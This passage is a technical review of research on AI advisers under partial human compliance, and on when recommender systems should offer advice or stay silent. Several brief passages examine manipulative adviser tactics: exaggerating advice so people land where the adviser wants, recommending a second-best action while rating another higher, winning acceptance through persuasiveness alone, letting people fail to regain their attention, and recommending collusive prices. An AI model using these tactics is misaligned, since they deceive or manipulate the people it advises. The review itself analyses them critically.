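With a discount of 0.5, the baseline policy reaches State 4 after two moves, for a total of 0.5. Someone who follows the whole plan also reaches State 4 after two moves but collects a discounted 0.05 on the way, for a total of 0.55. State 2 could represent a new treatment that the doctor isn't used to prescribing.

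Now suppose the person follows half of the advice. Half the time they enter State 2, which they would never have visited alone. From there they follow the plan to State 4 or revert to habit and end up in State 5, with equal probability. Their return is 0.275, little more than half of what they would have earned with no advice at all. For any θ, the return from this plan is

return = 0.5 + θ × (θ − 0.95)

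so the plan beats the baseline only if the person follows more than 95% of it.

Reverting to habit in State 2 explains only part of the loss. The plan also mistakenly recommends going from State 3 to State 5. This does no harm if the person follows all the advice, because they never reach State 3, but someone who follows half of it often does. If the adviser corrects this recommendation, the return at θ = 0.5 rises to 0.4 and the break-even point falls to 0.9. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give formulas for both break-even points, 0.95 for the original plan and 0.9 for the best recommendations.

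| θ | Original plan | Corrected plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.419 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.350 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

People who stray from an adviser's plan will end up in situations the plan avoids, so the adviser also needs good recommendations for those situations. When θ is below 0.9, the best it can do here is recommend what the person would have done anyway.

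The losses can be much larger when the future counts for more. With a discount factor of 0.99, following the whole original plan raises the return from 98.0 to 98.1, but following half of it lowers the return to about 49. The plan beats no advice only when θ is above 99.95%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which the ordinary best plan does arbitrarily worse than no advice.

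The table also shows that, in this model, more acceptance often doesn't lead to better decisions when the plan is fixed. The return from the original plan falls as θ rises to about 0.48. But if the adviser chooses the best recommendations for each θ, the return never falls as θ rises and is never below the baseline. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that raising compliance is always worthwhile, but this holds only if the adviser has the right model of the problem.

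### When partial adherence beats both policies

Suppose State 5 gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 0, and the adviser keeps the original plan. The person's habit is now right in State 2 and the plan is right in State 3, but neither policy alone reaches the state where it is right. A person who follows half of the advice sometimes reaches one of these states and chooses well there, and so earns 0.775, compared with 0.5 for the baseline and 0.55 for the plan. The mixture beats both policies at any θ between 0.05 and 1.

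This is complementarity, and it can occur only if neither policy is optimal, since no mixture can beat an optimal policy. But it is a weak argument for keeping a person involved. An adviser that knew the reward in State 5 would recommend going from State 1 to State 2 and then to State 5, and would also recommend going from State 3 to State 5. Someone who followed all of this advice would earn 1.05, and someone who followed half of it would earn 0.9. The person in this model knows nothing that the adviser couldn't know, whereas the doctors who did better with an AI than the AI did alone presumably saw things that it missed.

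### Following half of the advice in different ways

The recommendations that are best when people refuse at random, as the model seems to assume, are also best under some very different accounts of refusal. They remain best if the person's adherence varies independently from one step to the next, with an average of θ. They are also best if an opponent sets adherence anywhere between θ and 1 to make the outcome as bad as possible, because the opponent can't do more damage against them than by setting it to θ everywhere. This holds whether the opponent must pick one level for each state, one for each moment, or a single level for everything. So the adviser needn't know whether people refuse because of hidden information, conflicting goals or inattention, provided that adherence never drops below θ.

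However, the result doesn't cover people who decide once whether to follow the whole plan. Suppose half of all people follow all of it and the other half ignore it. In the original example they earn 0.525 on average, compared with 0.275 if everyone follows half of the recommendations. The ordinary best plan is then the best advice at any θ, because nobody reverts to habit halfway through. The acceptance rate is 50% in both cases, so an adviser can't use the average rate to choose between the two plans. The choice depends on whether the same person follows one recommendation and ignores the next.

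### How much it matters in less artificial problems

The five-state example is designed so that partial adherence lowers the reward. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also simulated two problems from the research literature. In one, an owner decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out, and in the other, a doctor chooses a drug dose for a patient who moves between five states of health and may die. Higher doses earn less reward because they are more invasive. If the advice is always followed, the best plan is a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three.

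| Problem | Baseline policy | Ordinary plan is best from θ = | Largest loss from using it at lower θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Always wait | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | 0.20 | Near 0 |

What people do when they ignore the advice seems to matter as much as how often they ignore it. Doctors who fall back on high doses treat patients more invasively than necessary, while those who fall back on low doses leave very sick patients undertreated. When the machine's owner had the more sensible habit of repairing the machine once it broke, the largest loss fell from 13.3% to 4.0%.

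*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that found a similar result with human participants. They set prices in competition with each other, and an algorithm recommended prices that would have let them collude. After someone deviated, it recommended a period of punishment before returning to collusion. Prices stayed below those in markets without advice, because participants overrode the recommendations in ways that prolonged the punishment. Prices would have been high if everyone had followed the recommendations, and should have matched those in markets without advice if everyone had ignored them. The lower prices would have benefited customers, but partly following the advice left sellers worse off than having no advice.

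### When people accept some recommendations more readily

In the pricing experiment, participants followed between 50% and 79% of recommendations to charge a price of 4, and were especially likely to override those that involved punishment. A single θ can't describe this variation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to let θ depend on the state and the recommended action because, for example, doctors accept a small change in dosage more readily than a large one. The problem still reduces to an ordinary MDP if the baseline policy is deterministic.

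Once θ depends on the action, the best advice can differ from the best decision even when there is only one decision to make. Suppose a health app considers a daily run worth 10 to someone, a daily walk 8, and what they do now 4. If the person would accept advice to run with probability 0.2 and advice to walk with probability 0.7, then

- recommending the run is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2
- recommending the walk is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

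McLaughlin and Sinchaisri give the general condition in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. A second-best action is the better advice if the increase in acceptance rate, multiplied by that action's advantage over the baseline, exceeds the loss in quality multiplied by the best action's acceptance rate. Here the first product is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the second is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the condition is met. Recommending the second-best action is most attractive when the person's habits are poor, because almost any change is then an improvement.

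Their theorem needs two corrections. First, it assumes that people are more likely to accept a recommendation the closer it is to optimal. The best action would then also be the easiest to accept, so recommending anything else can help only when this assumption fails, as with the run. Second, the formula values each action as though every later decision will be optimal, when it should allow for the chance that people won't follow later advice either. In the five-state example with θ = 0.5, it would recommend going to State 2, which is the mistake that the adherence-aware MDP avoids.

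This also raises a question of honesty that doesn't arise when θ is constant, because the app recommends the walk while rating the run higher. Someone who would gladly have run is worse off. The app could mention both and explain the difference, but in these models the adviser can name only one action.

The problem is sharper with numerical advice, because people often settle between their own estimate and the adviser's. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore replaces the choice between accepting and reverting with a probability for every action the person might take, given the recommendation and the situation. For example, a driver advised to accelerate at a certain rate may accelerate a little less. An adviser that knows this can exaggerate to compensate. If someone's first estimate is 40, the right answer is 60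 and they always move halfway, advice of 80 will bring them to 60. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) treats recommendations this way, as a means of moving the final decision towards the adviser's objective. Exaggeration can backfire, however, if the person adopts half of all advice outright and ignores the rest. Their average weight of advice is the same, but they would end up at either 80 or 40 and always be wrong, whereas honest advice of 60 would make them right half the time.

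### Learning θ and the baseline from behaviour

An adviser seldom knows θ in advance. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, combine the adherence-aware MDP with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and adjusts them after every step. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Alongside the table, their adviser keeps a running estimate of θ:

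new θ = (n × old θ + 1 if the person followed the advice, or + 0 if not) ÷ (n + 1)

The algorithm estimates θ, the probability that a person follows a recommendation, as the share they have followed so far. If someone has followed 6 of 10 recommendations and then follows the next, the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.64. The algorithm uses this estimate to weigh the consequences of a recommended action against those of a baseline action. Faros and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the optimal values if rewards are bounded and the adjustments to the estimates shrink at a suitable rate. They assume that θ is constant and that the adviser already knows the baseline policy. That policy must be deterministic so that the adviser can tell when the person has reverted to it.

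Even then, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, θ can't be estimated from cases where the recommendation matches the baseline action. If the advice matches the person's habit 80% of the time and they follow half of the remaining advice, counting the matches as adherence would put θ at 90%. In the five-state example, that estimate is just high enough for the corrected plan to look harmless, when it would actually reduce the return by a fifth.

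Leaving these cases out creates the opposite risk. An adviser that estimates θ to be low will recommend the baseline, and will learn nothing more about θ while it does. It may therefore never discover that the person has become willing to follow better advice, much as the doctor who stops performing biopsies never finds out how good the machine is. Occasionally recommending something other than the person's habit would fix this, though with some loss if the person lapses afterwards.

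When the adviser knows only that θ lies in some range, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's cautious approach is to use the recommendations for the lowest value in the range, which have the best worst case. In the five-state example, if the estimate runs from 0.85 to 0.95, the adviser should recommend the baseline. This gives up a gain of at most 0.024 to avoid a loss of about the same size.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri estimate the baseline too. Their compliance-aware reinforcement learning models how people respond to recommendations separately from how their actions affect the environment. It needs records that include some periods without advice, such as a gradual rollout or an outage. The adviser estimates the baseline policy from those periods, then uses the periods with advice to estimate how acceptance depends on the situation, the recommendation and what the person would otherwise have done.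 With both estimates and a model of the environment, it can simulate new recommendations before anyone receives them. It can also calculate, for each state, how much people lose through their habits and what share of that loss the current advice recovers. Better advice would help most in states where the loss is large and current advice recovers little of it. In other states, the adviser might say nothing.

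This method assumes that the advice affects outcomes only through the person's action. A recommendation that distracts a driver or delays a doctor would break that assumption.

### Small changes that people can adopt

Another approach is to change as little as possible. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, give people a single tip, a simple if-then rule, instead of advice at every step. Their algorithm first uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that performs very well but is too complicated to explain. It then compares this policy with records of what people do and looks for the simple rule that would best close the gap, giving more weight to the actions that matter most for long-term performance. The tip depends on people's current habits, so an important rule that everyone already follows would be useless.

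Bastani and colleagues tested this with an online game in which participants ran a virtual kitchen. They assigned chopping, cooking and plating to workers with different strengths, and tried to complete the orders as quickly as possible. Sometimes it was better to leave a worker idle until a suitable task came up. In the normal version, participants played three identical rounds. In the disrupted version, they played two rounds, then four more after the chef left, so they had to unlearn what had worked before. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive the algorithm's tip, no tip, or a tip from a simpler source, such as other players' suggestions or descriptive statistics.

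Participants given the algorithm's tip performed substantially better than the others. As they gained experience, they also improved in ways that the tip didn't mention, which suggests that they understood the reason for it. Bastani and colleagues knew that the tip could do harm, because someone who follows a tip perfectly may do worse overall if they don't adjust the rest of their work to fit, as happens in State 2 of the five-state example. The experiment suggests that people can make that adjustment when the change is small. It is less clear that they could in a workplace with random demand, since the kitchen game had no randomness.

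Grand-Clément and Pauphilet object that work of this kind assumes people will follow advice completely if it is simple enough. A designer could combine the two approaches by choosing the tip that does best at a realistic θ. But if people will accept changes in only a limited number of states, and the adviser wants to guard against the worst selection of those states, even approximating the result of a given plan can be computationally intractable.

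A case study by McLaughlin and Sinchaisri suggests that how specific the advice is also matters. In experiments with 490 people, players drove an electric car along a route and decided where to stop and how much to charge. Some were told exactly how much to charge, while others received a strategy, such as charging for this stretch and the next. After three rounds with advice they played on without it. The table gives the percentage of choices within five minutes of optimal:

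| Kind of advice | With advice | Afterwards, familiar route | Afterwards, new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact amount | 82% | 52% | 47% |
| Strategy | 51% | 68% | 61% |

These rates, which McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call compliance rates, measure how often players chose the best action, and they include players who would have chosen it anyway. Players who received a strategy also had to work out the amount themselves, so they may have chosen poorly without refusing the advice. Some of the paper's other figures can't be right. For example, it reports that players' habits lost them an average of 41 minutes at one exit, where the best and worst actions differ by only 23 minutes. The reversal after the advice ended is plausible, but the paper is not strong evidence for its size.

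### Baselines that nobody has observed

All of these models require an estimate of what the person would do without advice. In the five-state example, the harm occurs in State 2, where the person has never been, so records of their past decisions can't show what they would do there. The estimate is therefore least certain in the unfamiliar situations that make a good plan dangerous.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that an adviser can plan for the worst of a set of plausible baseline policies, and that this remains tractable if what the person might do in one state doesn't restrict what they might do in another. An adviser that knew nothing about the person's behaviour in State 2 would assume they might go to State 5, and would again recommend entering State 2 only if θ was at least 0.9. This approach is safe, but it would keep people away from any new treatment until they followed nearly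 all of the advice about it.

Advice can also change the baseline, as the kitchen players' improvement shows, and a model with a fixed baseline leaves out the benefit of this learning. If a few visits to State 2 taught the person to go on to State 4, the loss would be temporary, and an adviser that always recommended the old habit would prevent them from learning.

### When θ depends on the advice

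Holding θ constant also assumes that people follow bad recommendations as readily as good ones. But in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people accepted contrary advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the five-state example with θ = 0.5, the original plan leaves the person 0.225 worse off, and 0.125 of that comes from following the bad recommendation in State 3. Someone who recognised that recommendation as bad and refused it would avoid more than half of the loss.

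Over time, good advice may earn trust and bad advice may lose it. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) sets the probability that a worker follows advice to rest or drink water equal to the worker's current level of trust, which changes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet chose not to model how adherence changes, because they suspect such a model would be intractable for problems with many stages and because any particular theory of why people refuse might be wrong. They suggest re-estimating θ as new observations come in. This keeps the estimate current, but the recommendations can't take future changes in adherence into account.

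*A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) models a person with a hidden internal state, which can include trust, self-confidence and their reading of the situation. Each recommendation can change this state, and the person may respond with any action, not only the recommended one or a habitual one. The adviser plans for these changes by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Dave and colleagues prove that it can advise optimally by tracking only the visible situation and its probabilities for the hidden state. Since nobody has an exact model of a person, they also bound the error from using an approximate one. If its predicted probabilities for the person's next action are off by at most ε in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of actions), the predicted reward for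 that step is off by at most 2ε times the maximum reward. With ε = 0.1, this bound is a fifth of the maximum reward, and the errors can add up over many steps.

*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model that an adviser can learn while advising. Each patient has a capacity for engaging with treatment, which partly carries over from one day to the next. Receiving a recommendation can lower this capacity because it is a burden, and following one can lower it through fatigue or raise it through habit. The higher the capacity, the more likely the patient is to follow the next recommendation. For example, a patient might start with a 62% chance of following advice, with four fifths of their capacity carrying over each day and each recommendation lowering it by 0.5 on the model's scale. If the patient receives a recommendation every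 day and following it doesn't affect capacity, the chance falls to 21% by the seventh day and eventually to 12%. An adviser that kept planning around the θ it measured on the first day would soon be badly wrong.

Pulick and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated patients based on data from a trial to reduce sitting at work. Simple rules that ignored the future did well enough for some types of patient, but planning around burden and habit helped considerably for others. For these, the algorithm's average loss in the worst cases was a half to a third of the next best method's.

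## Models of when to stay silent

An adviser needs the option to stay silent if each recommendation can make a person less likely to follow the next. This option would add nothing in the adherence-aware MDP, where recommending what the person would have done anyway has the same effect as silence. Silence becomes useful when giving advice has a downside. Researchers have modelled this downside as a disturbance to a person who doesn't want help, a fixed penalty for each message, the effort of resolving a disagreement, or a loss of attention that weakens later advice.

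### When the person probably wants help

The oldest of these rules comes from LookOut, an email assistant described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). LookOut analysed each message a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then either do nothing or open the calendar with a draft appointment, which the person could edit or dismiss.

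Let the cost be what the person loses when they get help they don't want, and the benefit what they gain when they get help they do want, both compared with being left alone. If *p* is the probability that they want help, offering it is worth *p* × benefit − (1 − *p*) × cost. This is positive when

*p* > cost ÷ (cost + benefit)

If an unwanted draft has a value of −1 and a wanted one has a value of 4, the assistant should speak when the chance that the person wants help is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. It should therefore speak even when there is a 75% chance that the person doesn't want help.

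The threshold depends on the situation. An interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task. If the harm rises from 1 to 4, the threshold rises to 0.5. Help may benefit someone in a hurry more. If the benefit rises to 9 while the harm stays at 1, the threshold falls to 0.1. A larger screen reduces the harm, because the calendar no longer covers what the person was reading.

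Horvitz also lets the assistant ask whether the person wants help. Asking is less disruptive than opening an unwanted calendar but slower than helping right away. Suppose asking loses 0.25 when the person doesn't want help and gains 3 when they do. The assistant should then stay silent when the probability that the person wants help is below about 8%, ask when it is between 8% and 43%, and open the calendar above that. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on longer messages before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited before offering it.

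People can need help and still refuse it. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate need and acceptance separately for an assistant built on a language model. It speaks when

P(accept) ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + P(need) × cost of a missed chance)

With costs of 1 and 4, the chance of acceptance must be at least 20% for the assistant to offer help if the person certainly needs it, and at least 50% if the probability of need is 25%. Rearranging the formula shows that it counts a false alarm as a cost only when the person refuses, not when they accept help they don't need. An assistant could therefore do well under this rule just by being persuasive.

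Such rules also require calibrated probabilities: among cases rated at 20%, the predicted outcome should occur about 20% of the time. Fu and colleagues tested thresholds on recorded computer activity using a poorly calibrated estimate of need. They scored each rule by F1, which combines the share of offers that were right with the share of opportunities the assistant caught. A plain threshold of 0.5 scored 81%, compared with 70% for the formula above and 47% for a version based on costs alone. The formula is better in theory, but it did worse than the plain threshold because it relied more on the bad estimate.

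### Suggestions that take time to read

Reading a suggestion takes time even when it turns out to be useful. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, apply Horvitz's approach to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code when a programmer pauses, and measure the cost in time. A suggestion is not worth showing if the probability of acceptance is below

(time to check it + delay in producing it) ÷ (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

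Suppose checking takes 3 seconds, the delay is 1 second, writing the code would take 25 seconds and editing the suggestion would take 5. The threshold is then (3 + 1) ÷ (25 − 5), or 0.2 again.

Most of these times are hard to predict. The researchers' best model, built with data from 535 programmers and 168,000 suggestions, explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They therefore built a method that predicts acceptance and hides the suggestions that programmers are least likely to accept. On the past data, it could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers would have rejected 95% of those. They would have accepted the other 5%, or about one in 80 of all suggestions.

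Acceptance also depended on what the programmer was doing at the time. In a separate dataset, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled their activity at each suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. An adviser that can't observe whether someone is reading or thinking may therefore mistake bad timing for a bad suggestion.

Predicted acceptance is a poor guide to *which* suggestion to show. Mozannar and colleagues found that rewarding the system for acceptance could lower the quality of its suggestions by favouring partial completions over complete pieces of code. A short fragment may be easy to accept but save little time. Because suggestions differ in how much time they save, using the same acceptance threshold for all of them would also be a mistake. If a suggestion would save ten minutes and takes four seconds to produce and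 check, it is worth showing even if the programmer has only a 1% chance of accepting it.

### A charge for every piece of advice

These rules account only for the current moment, but advice given now can change which situations come up later. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the adherence-aware MDP so that at each step the adviser can either recommend an action or "defer", the paper's term for abstaining.

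Each piece of advice subtracts a penalty β from the reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the adviser will then speak only where doing so, and advising as well as possible afterwards, would earn at least β more before penalties than staying silent to the end. Silence incurs no penalty, so a plan that begins with advice must earn at least as much as silence after its penalties are subtracted. Those penalties total at least β, so the plan must earn at least β more than silence before they are subtracted.

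This gain comes from the whole remaining plan, though, not only from the next message. Suppose advice now gains 0.1 and separate advice later gains 1. Giving both beats permanent silence by 1.1, but with a charge of β = 0.3 for each piece of advice, the adviser should give only the later one. The result is therefore a necessary condition for speaking, and it can't identify the most important moments by itself. Chen and colleagues propose ranking them by solving the problem with several values of β, where the advice that remains worthwhile at a high charge matters most.

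They illustrate this with a version of Flappy Bird in which a bird crosses a grid, earns 1 for each star and must avoid walls. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the second mostly walls, and the third both. One simulated player always goes for nearby stars and another always avoids nearby walls. Both follow 90% of advice, but only 70% of advice to climb steeply. With β at 0.3, the adviser left the star-chaser almost entirely alone in the first part and the wall-avoider mostly alone in the second, where each already played well.

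The adviser doesn't have to learn again for each value of the charge β, because β affects what the adviser should do but not how the game works or how the player responds to a given message. The adviser can therefore begin by trying out advice wherever its estimates are most uncertain, without aiming for a high score. Once the estimates are good enough, it can calculate a near-optimal policy for any β. A user who finds the advice tiresome could then raise β and get a new policy immediately.

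The learning could take a long time. The researchers' bound on the number of games grows with the fifth power of the game's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32. The player's habits and adherence must stay fixed during this time.

Few people could say what β should be, so Chen and colleagues offer an equivalent version in which the user sets a budget, such as an average of three pieces of advice per game, and the adviser finds the best way to use it. β is then the penalty that keeps the adviser within the budget. An individual game may still contain more advice than the average. A budget is easier to understand than a penalty, but the user still has to know how much advice is too much.

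### When only disagreement costs effort

A flat charge treats all advice alike, although confirming what a doctor already thinks may take much less effort than contradicting it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, assume that the person makes a first judgment and that only contrary advice has a cost. Writing α for the cost of reconciling one disagreement, the expected loss on a case is

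P(accept) × loss from the advised decision + P(reject) × loss from the first judgment + α if they differ

With α at 0.1 and a loss of 1 for each wrong decision, up to ten disagreements are worth having for each decision that they improve. On a yes-or-no question, contrary advice that is right with probability *q* is worth giving only if P(accept) × (2*q* − 1) is greater than α. This produces the following minimum standards for the adviser when α is 0.1:

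| Probability that the person accepts | Advice must be right more often than |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.1 | Never worth giving |

An adviser should therefore disagree with a person who is hard to persuade only when it is most confident. Under Wolczynski and colleagues' earlier method, the adviser stayed silent whenever the person was more likely to reject the advice than accept it. If someone had a 40% chance of accepting advice that was 95% likely to be right, the adviser would withhold it, even though giving it would prevent an average of 0.36 errors.

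The effort of reconciling disagreements can offset much of the benefit found in experiments. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, advice contradicted people in 34% of cases and raised their accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. If α were 0.1, meaning that ten disagreements were as bad as one error, reconciling them would offset 3.4 points of that gain, leaving 1.1. If seven disagreements were as bad as one error, the advice would do more harm than good.

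Wolczynski and colleagues tested their approach with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loans and employees leaving their jobs. One simulated heart specialist was right about 90% of men and 60% of women, but was 97.5% confident about everyone. An ordinary adviser, trained only to be accurate and to comment on every patient, made the outcome worse once the burden of disagreements was included. The selective adviser gave 65% of its advice about women, although most patients were men. The specialist was about twice as likely to accept the selective adviser's advice as the ordinary adviser's, because that advice was more confident and more accurate.

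The selective adviser had data on the specialist's judgments, confidence and willingness to accept advice. A hospital would have to collect these data for each doctor and keep them up to date. As in De Peuter and Kaski's tests, the simulated people's responses also matched the assumptions built into the adviser.

All of these models assume that a person who receives no advice does exactly what they would have done without an adviser, so even a well-informed adviser that relies on them may misjudge the effects of silence. If the adviser can see the person's first judgment and speaks whenever it disagrees, silence means that it agrees. In the earlier example of a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80%, the person is right in 90% of the cases where they agree, so someone who knows the rule can reasonably become more confident when they hear nothing. If the adviser also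 withholds disagreements that the person would probably reject, silence is weaker evidence, and anyone who still takes it for agreement will be overconfident. People who don't know the rule may instead take unexplained silence for failure or incompetence, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

### Attention as the price

In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer don't set a charge for advice at all. They treat the adherence level as engagement, which changes with experience. At each step a person faces a familiar or unfamiliar case and the adviser speaks or stays silent. Engagement then changes at a rate η:

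| What happens | New engagement |
|---|---|
| Adviser speaks; the person is right and would have been right alone | θ × (1 − η) |
| Adviser speaks and corrects a mistake | θ + η × (1 − θ) |
| Adviser speaks; the person ignores it and is wrong | θ + η × (1 − θ) |
| Adviser is silent; the person is wrong | θ + η × (1 − θ) |
| Adviser is silent; the person is right | θ |

Suppose a driver starts fully engaged and a car warns them three times about obstacles they have already seen. With η at 0.3, engagement falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. If the driver alone would handle an unfamiliar hazard correctly 30% of the time, a correct warning would raise this to 100% at full engagement but only to 54% after the redundant warnings. One useful warning would then raise engagement to 0.54.

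The model therefore implies a penalty for redundant advice that grows with the person's engagement, θ. At a rate of 0.3, a redundant alert lowers engagement by 0.3θ. Advice in an unfamiliar case raises accuracy by 0.7θ, so the alert lowers accuracy in the next such case by 0.7 × 0.3θ, or 0.21θ. Each further piece of advice shrinks the remaining loss of engagement by 30%. If all later advice comes in unfamiliar cases, and later rewards count in full, the accuracy losses add up to 0.7θ. A needless interruption thus loses 0.7 of a correct decision when the person is fully engaged, but only 0.24 when their engagement is 0.34. A fixed β can't reproduce this difference.

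Under the rule that people become more engaged after their own mistakes, an adviser could regain someone's attention by letting them fail. At these settings that would be a bad strategy, because staying silent in an unfamiliar case would save an average of 0.09θ of engagement but immediately lose 0.7θ of accuracy. It could be worthwhile with other settings, or for an adviser that put more weight on keeping its audience.

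### How much planned silence gains

The adviser can't observe engagement directly, so Steyvers and Mayer solve the problem of when to speak as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In their illustrative run of 100 decisions, familiar and unfamiliar cases alternated in blocks of 20, and the person was always right about familiar cases. The person made 91% of decisions correctly when the adviser followed the POMDP solution, 85% when it always spoke and 77% when it never did. Under the POMDP solution, the adviser stayed silent in familiar cases, which kept the person listening for the unfamiliar ones.

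The researchers then varied one setting at a time while the familiarity of cases switched at random, with a default chance of 10% at each step.

| Setting | Planned timing | Always on | Always off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Person is right in 70% of unfamiliar cases | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Person is right in 80% of familiar cases | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
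| Person is right in 70% of familiar cases | 76.8% | 76.8% | 50.1% |
| Familiarity has a 50% chance of switching | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |

With the default settings, planned timing beats constant advice by only 3 points, much less than the benefit of having advice at all. The advantage rises to 6 points when engagement changes slowly, because people then take longer to recover from redundant advice. It disappears when people make enough mistakes in familiar cases, because the best plan the method found was then to give advice every time.

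The advantage also almost disappears when each case is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar, whatever came before. This is probably because the simulated adviser learns how familiar a case is only after deciding whether to speak, so it has to guess from the previous case. By the update rule, an adviser that knew in advance and spoke only in unfamiliar cases would keep engagement at 70% on average, compared with about 35% under constant advice, and the person would be right about 89.5% of the time. If this is right, the model shows that knowing when someone needs help is valuable and that planning adds little without that knowledge.

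Two of the model's assumptions limit what it can show. First, it assumes the advice is always correct, so following it never does harm and the only reason for silence is to protect attention. A real adviser also has reason to stay silent when it might talk someone out of a right answer. Second, it assumes an update rule that the researchers had no behavioural data to test. The rule requires people to know whether they would have been right without the advice, which a driver may know about an obstacle but a doctor may not know about a diagnosis.

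Later work by the same researchers supports part of the rule. Mayer and Steyvers (2025), in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, gave 198 people a visual task, with help that they could turn off in some conditions. How often pop-ups had recently appeared predicted when people turned the help off, and task difficulty predicted when they turned it back on. But Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, reports that people were slow to turn help back on even when it was clearly useful. In the model, engagement falls and recovers at the same rate η, and one useful piece of advice helps restore it. Someone who has switched the adviser off won't receive that advice, so the model may understate the damage from a run of redundant messages.

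### Overload, lost trust or too little exposure

Redundancy is only one possible reason why people stop responding. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three others, using the example of a judge who sees an algorithm's risk score for some defendants. Each model starts from a baseline probability that the judge follows contrary advice and adjusts it according to the judge's experience so far:

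- Under limited capacity, the probability falls as the judge sees high-risk scores in a larger share of cases, whether or not the scores are correct.
- Under lost trust, it falls as the judge sees the algorithm make errors in a larger share of cases.
- Under exposure, it rises as the judge sees scores in a larger share of cases, because people prefer to follow a consistent procedure and may ignore information that they get only occasionally.

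Contrary to the other models, the exposure model implies that an adviser that often stays silent will have less influence when it does speak.

Sending fewer alerts can help more patients, even if staff trust every alert and never tire of them, because staff have time to act on only some of them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a hospital in which a physician assistant receives alerts about patients at risk but can monitor only a limited number per shift, first come, first served. Suppose the assistant can check 10 patients. If the system flags 40 patients, of whom 10 need treatment, the assistant will find an average of 2.5 of them. If a stricter threshold flags 12 patients, of whom 6 need treatment, the assistant will find an average of 5.

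Simply giving less advice would not separate these explanations, because three of the four predict the same result. The formulas differ more when an experiment changes what kind of advice people receive. The table shows what each model predicts for the acceptance of contrary advice:

| Change | Limited capacity | Lost trust | Redundancy | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a random half of the advice | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls |
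| Add correct low-risk scores where the person would be right anyway | No change | No change | Falls | Rises |
| Replace wrong alerts with the same number of right ones | No change | Rises | Not covered | No change |
| Show more high-risk and fewer low-risk scores, equally accurate and useful | Falls | No change | No change | No change |

For errors to reduce trust, people must also find out about them. Judges can't learn whether an algorithm was wrong about a defendant they jailed, so its false alarms may do little to reduce their trust. An experiment could test whether seeing errors makes people accept less advice by revealing outcomes to some participants immediately and to others only at the end. If acceptance falls equally in both groups, visible errors are not the cause.

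The usual experimental design can hide these effects. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw risk scores in even-numbered cases only. Comparing those cases with the rest gives the effect of scores on a judge who sees them half the time, which may not be the effect of showing them always. Suppose that following every score would raise the jailing rate by 20 points, that the judge's baseline probability of following a score is 50%, and that half of the scores are high-risk. The probability changes by 0.4 times the relevant share of cases:

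| Model | Effect when half of cases have scores | Effect when all do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 14 points | 18 points |
| Limited capacity | 8 points | 6 points |

The half-and-half trial would underestimate the effect of full adoption in the first model and overestimate it in the second. The trial's researchers had tested whether a score in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu point out that the test compared different orders of the same cases, which leaves the judge's average exposure to scores unchanged, so it could not have detected such effects. They propose giving different judges scores in different shares of their cases. When they simulated such designs with the Wisconsin data, the estimated effect changed up to tenfold for some groups of defendants. The simulated judges responded as the models assume, so the simulations show how much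 the choice of design could matter but don't provide evidence of how real judges behave.

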